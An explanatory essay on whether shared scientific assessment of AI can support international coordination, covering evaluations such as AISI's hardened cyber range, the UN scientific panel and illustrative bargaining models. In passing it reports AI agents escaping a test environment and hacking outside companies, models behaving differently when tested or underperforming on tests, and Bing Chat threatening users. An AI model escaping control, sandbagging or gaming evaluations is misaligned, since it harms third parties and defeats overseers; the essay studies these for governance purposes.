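# Shared scientific assessment and the feasibility of global coordination on AI

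## What it means for states to share an assessment of AI

Global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that states adopt common or compatible rules for how companies and governments build and use it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people in every country use them or live with the effects, so no state can manage the risks through its own laws alone. In November 2026, six states and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

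Many governments and scientists think that states can act together only if they share evidence about what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. That evidence is hard to get in time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on weak evidence may lock in rules that do not work, but may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. Most states also cannot test the most capable models themselves, and the states that can test them do not fully trust each other's results.

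### Assessment, evaluation and verification

Suppose a group of states agrees that no company may release a model that can attack a computer network unaided. This rule depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a rule or commitment takes effect. Some developers already set such thresholds for themselves. Under the safety framework of OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Turning such a threshold into a rule between states takes three separate activities, which people often confuse.

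A scientific assessment is an expert review of existing evidence, written to inform governments. For the network rule, the reviewers would gather what researchers, companies and security agencies have published about AI and cyberattacks, and judge how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues did this in February 2026, as part of a much wider review. They reported growing evidence, drawn from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks. They made no policy recommendations. Such a review can help a government decide whether the rule is worth having, but it cannot settle whether a model that a company finished last week breaks it.

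That takes an evaluation, a test of what a particular AI system can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported one on 1 December 2026 that comes close to the example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The evaluators gave each model a computer connected to the network, but no login details for the network's Windows systems, and set it the single objective of taking administrative control of the research department's machines. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

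It is less clear whether those two models would break the rule than the success rate suggests. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. Help Net Security adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-staffed company. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than the test showed. The states would have to write down which network and defences the rule refers to before any test could decide a case.

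Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following an agreement's rules, typically by detecting violations. Under the network rule, a foreign government would want to know that a company released the same model it submitted for testing and has not secretly released another. Even a perfect evaluation of the submitted model would not establish either point. Where the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres instead.

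Evaluation and verification overlap, which is probably why people confuse them. An inspector may need to test a model to find out whether its owner has followed the rule. But the inspector needs to learn much less from the test than a scientist would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a minimal design in which a compliance test outputs only "yes" or "no", to reveal as little sensitive information as possible.

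### How evaluators test a model

The simplest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. For the network rule, a benchmark might consist of several hundred small hacking puzzles. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and two institutes can easily compare their scores. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top. They also report that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it weakens every kind of test, since a model that behaves well only when tested can pass and still be dangerous.

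In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. They might look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request that gets past the model's safety restrictions. Red-teamers can change their approach as they learn about the system, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. But the result depends a good deal on who they are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many attempts they make. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

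A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. AISI did not measure uplift in the Zero Energy test. This matters for our example because a model that cannot attack a network unaided might still turn a mediocre hacker into a good one. A rule that applies only to models capable of unaided attacks would not cover that model.

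Simulated environments let evaluators watch a model work through a long task without harming anyone. One kind is the cyber range, a practice network built to be attacked. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The Jakarta Post reports that one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Even Zero Energy was a simplification, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

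How much an evaluator can learn also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model inputs and observe its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the numbers the model computes to produce an answer and see how changing them would alter the result. Grey-box access covers only some of those internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that black-box results are less certain because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the outcome is sensitive to the techniques they use. If the evaluator has access only to the public version of the model, safeguards may also hide what the model could do without them.

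Some private assessors now get much more than black-box access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, OpenAI will give them source code, training data and saved versions of its models, and let them talk to the engineers responsible. However, OpenAI chose these assessors, and none of them is a government.

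### What states can share

States can share findings by reading the same report, and share methods by testing in the same way. They can also share the ability to check, so that each state can repeat or audit a test. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something like all three at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he called for a shared understanding of emerging risks, comparable assessments with common terminology, and more capacity for countries to test AI in their local contexts.

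Findings are the easiest thing for states to share, because they can simply pass on a published report. Sharing methods takes more work, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra show why states would want to do it. The security firm Irregular tested the model in September 2026. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on simulated network attacks but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten AISI's hardened network every time. The two results need not conflict, because the targets were different. But under our rule, a state relying on Irregular's test might have allowed the model, while one relying on AISI's might have banned it.

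National institutes have started to narrow such gaps. Ten of them have agreed on a first guidance document, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Britain and Canada went further in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to sharing information and best practice, and to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

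Far fewer states can check findings than can read them. Any government can read about Zero Energy, but to repeat the test it would need a comparable network, people who know how to run the experiment, and a version of the model with the cyber safeguards off, which only OpenAI can supply. These are much harder to obtain than the $168 for a run. Secrecy also makes checking harder, sometimes for good reasons. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible between evaluators but would still withhold sensitive cyber datasets, both to prevent misuse and to keep test material from contaminating later results. A foreign government that wanted to repeat the test would then lack material it needs.

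Even a state with a strong institute can lose the ability to check AI models for itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. That goodwill was not enough in autumn 2026, because the Trump administration had asked US developers not to give AISI new models before release, a request it had reversed by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, British officials could read what the companies published about those models but could not test them before release. Asked how durable the new arrangement was, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome",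 according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### The institutions

The main international efforts to share evidence about advanced AI are all recent:

- Bletchley summit, November 2023: governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England asked for an international evidence base on general-purpose AI.
- National AI institutes, from 2023: Britain founded AISI in November 2023 and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count; the US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* recalls.
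- The Network, 2024: institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had a different name, with the word "safety" in it, until late 2025.
- International AI Safety Report, January 2025 and February 2026: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this expert review, and China is among the countries that nominated advisers to the second edition.
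- UN Panel, August 2025: the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 and received their Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* that July.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel produce assessments, and the national institutes run evaluations. None of the listed bodies is responsible for verifying an agreement between states.

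### Five views and four questions

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about whether coordination is feasible. Some think states need a shared assessment first, because governments that do not accept the same facts will not accept the same rules. Finlay (2026) argues along similar lines in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that durable action depends on shared scientific foundations. Others think states can agree on rules before the evidence is settled and revise them as they learn more. Some would have the leading states assess AI for themselves and deal with each other directly, much as the parties to nuclear treaties have used their own satellites and signals intelligence to watch one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws on that practice for its draft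 treaty. Supporters of the Network think it is enough for national institutes to test in comparable ways. The most demanding view is that an assessment is shared only if every state can check it. This view has something in common with the call for "robust capacity-building" that Iraq's delegate made on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

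These views differ on whether shared science has changed what states agree to in other fields, whether today's tests of AI systems are good enough to support an agreement, whether outside assessors can get the access they need, and whether rival states could trust the same assessor.

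## The view that shared assessment must come first

When the UN Panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, António Guterres argued for starting with a shared assessment, saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him and Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, who said that "to act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems".

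The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, gave a reason to think such an understanding is within reach. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, she described 40 people from 37 countries who had never worked together but looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". She said science gave them a common language that politics often cannot, and she hoped governments could now do the same. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about experts, who serve on the Panel in a personal capacity and give up nothing by agreeing. A scientist who accepts that a class of models is dangerous does not have to stop her country's companies from selling it.

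Under this view, governments can act before the science is finished. On the day of the launch, Guterres also told them "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*. Together, his remarks suggest that he wants a common starting point, even a preliminary one, and expects states to begin work on rules as soon as they have it.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) makes the most careful version of the argument. It calls shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for the progress states have made on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, but says that such understanding does not guarantee cooperation. A case in which states acted together before they shared the science would therefore count against the claim, but a case in which scientists agreed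 and states still did nothing would not. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, draws a similar lesson from climate and biodiversity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He thinks assessment can spur collective action when it is both scientifically credible and politically legitimate, and that institutions weaken when they lose that balance.

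Pouget and colleagues also expect AI to be harder than climate change. A climate scientist can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but much of the best data on frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Nobody systematically collects or publishes information about what current systems can do, and expert consensus shifts as developers release new systems.

### How experts change what governments want

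In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argues that governments often do not know their interests when a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain. They work them out with help from the experts they consult. On this view, a scientific report can change what a state does by helping it decide what its interests are, as well as by helping it bargain for them.

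Haas calls a group of experts who play this role an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- Values: principles that give them a reason to act.
- Causal beliefs: an account of what produces the problem, and so of which policies might reduce it.
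- Standards of validity: criteria for weighing and accepting evidence in their field.
- A policy enterprise: a set of practices that they apply to the problem, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

The process begins with uncertainty, which officials may not recognise until a crisis or shock exposes how little they understand a problem. They then look for advice. The experts may tell them directly what their country's interest is, or explain how the problem works so that officials can deduce it. A government that has changed its mind may then influence others, making their policies more likely to converge. Finally, members of the network gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats. Haas thinks cooperation can then last even when no state is powerful enough to impose it.

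One of his examples is the ozone layer. Ministers could not see whether it was thinning. They needed someone to explain the chemistry before they could tell whether their countries would gain from a ban on the chemicals responsible, and what to ask for in a negotiation. The same might be true of AI. A government that sees frontier models mainly as an industry it wants to lead could, after learning how they behave in tests, come to see them as a threat to its own power grid as well.

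The nuclear case may be closer to AI, because the main parties were rivals. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international understanding of nuclear arms control. He describes this community as a collection of factions that shared some ground against common opponents. If he is right, experts do not have to agree on everything, and a shared assessment can start in one country, rather than in an international body, and then spread.

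Haas acknowledges that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts divide into camps, politics tends to decide the issue. He adds that how far governments follow experts also depends on how power is distributed between states. He cites G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only in areas away from the "political whirl". Frontier AI is not such an area, because Washington and Beijing both treat it as a matter of national strength.

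AI experts are also less united than Ressa's account of the Panel might suggest. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished in September 2026 between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate from that knowledge, where they still disagree. The Panel's members probably share standards for weighing evidence, but it is less clear that they share causal beliefs about the most serious risks. The Panel also does not recommend policies, which Haas's communities often do. By his definition, the Panel is at most one part of an epistemic community.

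### An example with two states

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how shared evidence could make an agreement possible. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

Suppose states A and B are deciding whether to restrict a class of models, such as those that can attack a computer network unaided. Each state that restricts the class loses 3 in sales and useful software. The class is dangerous with probability p. If it is, each state loses 10 unless both restrict, because an attacker can use either state's models against the other. Each state therefore expects to lose 10 × p without an agreement and 3 with one, so a joint restriction is worth having when p is above 0.3.

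Now suppose the two states test the models separately. A's tests suggest that p is 0.5, and B's suggest 0.2.

| Whose estimate | p | Expected loss without an agreement | Cost of restricting | Net gain from an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A alone | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| State B alone | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Pooled evidence, first case | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pooled evidence, second case | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

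A proposes a joint restriction, and B reasonably refuses because, on its own evidence, the deal would leave it worse off. The two states then pool what they know. B might learn that A's evaluators gave the models better tools, and raise its estimate. If both settle on 0.4, each expects to gain 1 from the agreement B had refused. Pooling evidence can also weaken the case for regulation. A might learn that a misconfigured router had made its practice network too easy, a flaw like the one in AISI's Zero Energy test. If both settle on 0.25, A should drop its proposal. That outcome is also useful because both states avoid a restriction whose burdens would outweigh its benefits.

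The example also shows that the argument assumes a lot. The states do not need the same estimate, only estimates that are both above 0.3. If A believed 0.9 and B believed 0.35, they would disagree widely about the science and still both want the deal. This threshold also depends on how much a state would lose from a restriction. If B would lose 5 instead of 3, it would want an agreement only when p was above 0.5, so it would still not want one at the pooled estimate of 0.4. The two states would then differ over what they stand to lose, though to outsiders this would look like a dispute about evidence.

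Even when both states accept 0.4, each still needs to believe that the other will restrict, because a state that restricts alone loses 3 and is no safer. If q is the chance that the other state keeps its word, the expected loss is 3 + 4 × (1 − q) from restricting and 4 from not restricting. Restricting is therefore better only when q is above 0.75. A learns nothing about q from pooled tests of the models, so it needs verification or some other reason to trust B.

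### When each state would rather let the other restrict

In the first example, a state that accepts that p is above 0.3 and expects its partner to restrict has good reason to restrict as well. Many shared problems are less favorable to cooperation. Suppose instead that each state loses 3 by restricting, but its restriction gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2, whatever the other state does. For simplicity, this example has no uncertainty.

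| | B restricts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| A abstains | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

If both restrict, each receives 2 from its own restriction and 2 from the other's, gives up 3, and ends up 1 ahead. But each does better by abstaining, whatever the other does. By abstaining, A gets 2 instead of 1 if B restricts, and gets nothing instead of losing 1 if B abstains. B faces the same choice, so both abstain and both miss the gain. Economists call it free-riding when a state benefits from another's restraint without restricting anything itself.

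A shared assessment cannot remove that incentive. The two states could agree on every number in the table and still both abstain. A penalty could help. If a state lost 2 in trade for breaking the agreement, it would end up with 0 by abstaining while the other restricted, and with 1 by keeping the agreement. This works only if someone can detect the breach and other states are willing to impose the penalty.

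AI probably resembles the first example for some harms and the second for others. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download and run it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out in its preliminary report that nobody can withdraw access after such a release. One state's decision to allow it could therefore undo the other's restriction, as in the first example. AI-assisted fraud is closer to the second, because each state's restrictions might reduce the total harm somewhat whatever others do. Supporters of shared assessment therefore have a good reply to the free-riding objection, which is that states need evidence to find out which problem they have. A penalty scheme designed for one may be unnecessary or too weak for the other.

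### What the UN Panel does

The UN Panel is the broadest attempt so far to give every state the same account of the evidence. Its founding resolution, 79/325, limits it to non-military uses of AI. In its preliminary report, the Panel describes its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel itself decides what to include. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

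The co-chairs argue that the Panel must not recommend policies if it is to be trusted. At the launch, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it makes no recommendations. The General Assembly has left policy discussion to a separate meeting of states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

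According to Ressa, the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures that run to May 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights. Its most important finding for supporters of shared assessment is the Panel's judgment that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic" and that evaluation methods are underdeveloped. The Panel contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessors check what manufacturers claim. It concludes that without something similar for AI, confidence in a system's safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill.

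The report is also useful because it shows where its members were uncertain. They could not say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to growth across economies. They found studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered biological agents, but described the extent of the danger as poorly understood. They also found only thin evidence on whether current methods of governing AI are effective. This last gap matters for the two-state example, which assumes that a joint restriction removes the danger completely. If a restriction stopped only half of the expected harm, it would be worth 3 only when p was above 0.6, so a pooled estimate of 0.4 would no longer justify it.

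Consensus reports may also understate risk. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. A government that took its estimate of p directly from such a report might therefore set it too low. Pouget and colleagues mention that critics have similarly accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

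The Panel reviews evidence and does not test models. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, and Bengio answered that making recommendations was not its role. In the two-state example, the Panel could compare the results A and B had published and explain why they differed, but it could not run a third test to settle the matter. If either state kept its results secret, the Panel would have less to compare, and the two governments might still disagree about as much after its report as before.

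Since July the Panel has shown that it can respond quickly to an event. On 21 September 2026 it issued its first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single issue. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. According to the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The Panel found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will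 stay controllable.

The brief fits Haas's account of how a shock creates demand for expert advice. It also shows how hard it is to avoid policy. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is quite close to a recommendation, although a very general one.

On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. They called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration is weak evidence that shared science leads to shared action, because the countries adopted it the day the brief came out and had probably agreed most of it beforehand. The incident itself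 may have influenced them more than the Panel's assessment of it.

The Panel can report quickly, but governments can more easily reject its findings, a drawback that Pouget and colleagues anticipated in 2024. They wanted independent scientists to write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and the UN to produce a separate, slower report with governments closely involved, as the IPCC does. Representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, in a process that typically takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues thought this negotiation had political value because officials who help to write a text are more likely to accept it. They warned that a purely technical, scientist-led process inside the UN could dilute the material on risks without gaining that legitimacy. The Panel is not purely technical, as its members include a philosopher and a journalist, but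 governments do not approve its text. It can therefore report within weeks of an event, but a government that dislikes the findings can more easily say that it never agreed to them.

More briefs should follow, and the Panel has named as possible subjects the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in courts and financial markets. The September brief covered none of these, so the list is evidently flexible. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In November 2026 Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). On that timetable, negotiators would have about six months to use the Panel's report before their deadline. They would do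 so without Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

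## The view that states can agree before the evidence is settled

Negotiators who keep to Guterres's timetable will have to write a framework for AI while scientists still disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are. People who hold the second view think that is acceptable, and want states to start with rules that make sense under uncertainty and change them as the evidence comes in.

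### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built their 2026 report around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence. They focused on risks from the most capable systems because scientific understanding is weakest there. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasizes the danger of waiting more, though it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

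Fast progress makes the problem worse because research and lawmaking both take time. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued through three years of treaty negotiations, the length would double between five and nine times. Leading systems that could handle a half-hour task when talks began could, by the end, handle a task of about 18 hours at the slower rate, or more than six working weeks at the faster one. The trend may not continue. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030, so negotiators cannot just write rules for the models they expect to exist in three years.

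Waiting may also produce less evidence than governments hope, because companies hold so much of it. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model performed on internal tests, and they often have more capable systems than those available to the public. A government could wait several years and still not learn these things unless it required companies to disclose them.

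### Making developers produce the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) mainly argues that states can agree before the evidence is settled. Casper and colleagues think that demanding a high standard of proof before regulating can stop the proof from ever appearing. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn much from it. Companies may also have legal reasons to avoid writing things down. The paper quotes advice from lawyers warning engineers that an email about a design flaw could later help the other side in court.

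They also argue that the existing evidence is a poor guide to accidents that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco case shows that companies can abuse such calls, but not that everyone who asks for more evidence about AI is wrong or insincere.

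Casper and colleagues' solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence and usually cost much less. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments.

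Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper's group found the article's recommendations vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Bommasani and a larger group set out a fuller position in July 2025, and the two sides now agree on a good deal. Bommasani's group also recalls how tobacco companies exploited uncertainty, and says policy should help produce evidence faster. It recommends testing before release, more disclosure to governments and the public, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

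The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Bommasani's group wants researchers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. It also favours defences that would be useful even without AI, such as fixing insecure software. Casper and colleagues worry that people will use uncertainty about marginal risk as another reason to wait. They quote the investor Martin Casado, who argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risks. A government could adopt most of the measures that both sides support without resolving this disagreement.

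Both groups write mainly about national policy. The international equivalent would be an agreement in which each government requires its own developers to produce evidence and shares enough of it with the other governments. Sharing the evidence is harder than requiring it, because it may include trade secrets or reveal how to misuse a model.

### Precaution and conditional commitments

Some supporters of early action would go beyond process rules, and they usually justify this with the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

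AI fits the condition about irreversibility quite well in at least one case, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The condition about cost is harder to apply, because a state cannot judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the harm is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there are no past data to calibrate such estimates for the most extreme risks. Cheap measures can still be worth taking across a wide range of estimates, so I don't read this as a case for doing nothing, but precaution gives much weaker support to an expensive restriction.

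The principle also leaves open who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares two answers. Luca Righetti recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify stepping in. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their systems are safe. The choice matters a lot when tests are inconclusive, because the first approach lets the developer go ahead and the second requires it to stop.

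In a conditional commitment, states agree now on the restriction they will impose if a stated finding appears. AI companies already make such "if-then" commitments in their safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. For instance, a developer would add stronger security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Several companies applied heightened safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. By acting before they had proof of danger, they came closer to Miotti and Wasil's approach than to Righetti's.

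The two-state example from the previous section shows what states could gain by agreeing early. Each state loses 3 if it restricts a class of models, and loses 10 if the class is dangerous and they do not both restrict. Suppose both put the chance of danger at 0.4, both keep their word, and tests will eventually reveal the truth. If they wait for that finding before they start negotiating, each loses 6 from a dangerous class before the restriction begins, compared with only 2 if they have agreed on the restriction in advance and can act sooner. The numbers are again only illustrative.

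| What the states do | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Wait for the finding, then negotiate | 0.4 × (6 + 3) = 3.6 |
| Restrict now | 3 |
| Agree now to restrict if the finding appears | 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2 |

The conditional agreement is best here because the restriction takes effect only if the states need it, and they lose no time negotiating it. But this depends on how reliable the tests are. If they missed a dangerous class half the time, the expected loss would rise to 0.4 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10) = 3, and restricting now would be just as good.

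Incentives are also a problem, because a state that expects to lose from the restriction has a reason not to look very hard for the finding that would trigger it. A conditional agreement therefore needs to specify who does the testing, how often, and what happens if two states' testers disagree. If states leave these points for later, they postpone much of the negotiation that the agreement was supposed to settle.

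### How much measurement each agreement needs

Some kinds of agreement require states to share more measurement than others. The table lists agreements from the least to the most demanding. This ordering is a judgement, and a badly drafted disclosure rule could be harder to check than a simple limit on computing power.

| Kind of agreement | What someone must measure | Who would do it | What a cheat could hide |
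|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Whether a serious event happened, and roughly how bad it was | The company, then its government | An event with no outside victim, or its true cause |
| Duties of process and disclosure | Whether the developer did the required work and reported it honestly | Auditors and national regulators | An unregistered model, or unfavourable results |
| Limits on computing power | How much computation went into a model | Developers and data centres, with inspectors checking | A secret data centre, or a large training run split into smaller ones |
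| Capability thresholds | What the model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it | Expert evaluators with deep access | A stronger version, or training to do badly on tests |

States can agree on notice of incidents first because they only have to settle which events to report, not how likely the next one is. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for this. Some incidents are also hard to conceal. When OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in July 2026, they hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those companies could have raised the alarm themselves. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, other governments would have had to rely on OpenAI or a leak to find out.

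Duties of process and disclosure are feasible now because an auditor can check that a report exists and covers the right subjects without knowing whether the model is safe. For the same reason, a developer can comply by running a weak test. Casper and colleagues would discourage this by publishing redacted versions of the documents and letting courts compare a company's practices with those of its competitors. An international agreement could copy the publication requirement more easily than the court review, since few governments would let a foreign court judge their leading AI company. Whistleblower protection also matters, because an employee may be the only person who knows about an unregistered model.

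Limits on computing power, or "compute", rely on a physical quantity. Developers train models on large numbers of specialised chips, and regulators can count the calculations those chips perform, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. States may therefore disagree about how much compute is dangerous, even though they can measure it fairly well.

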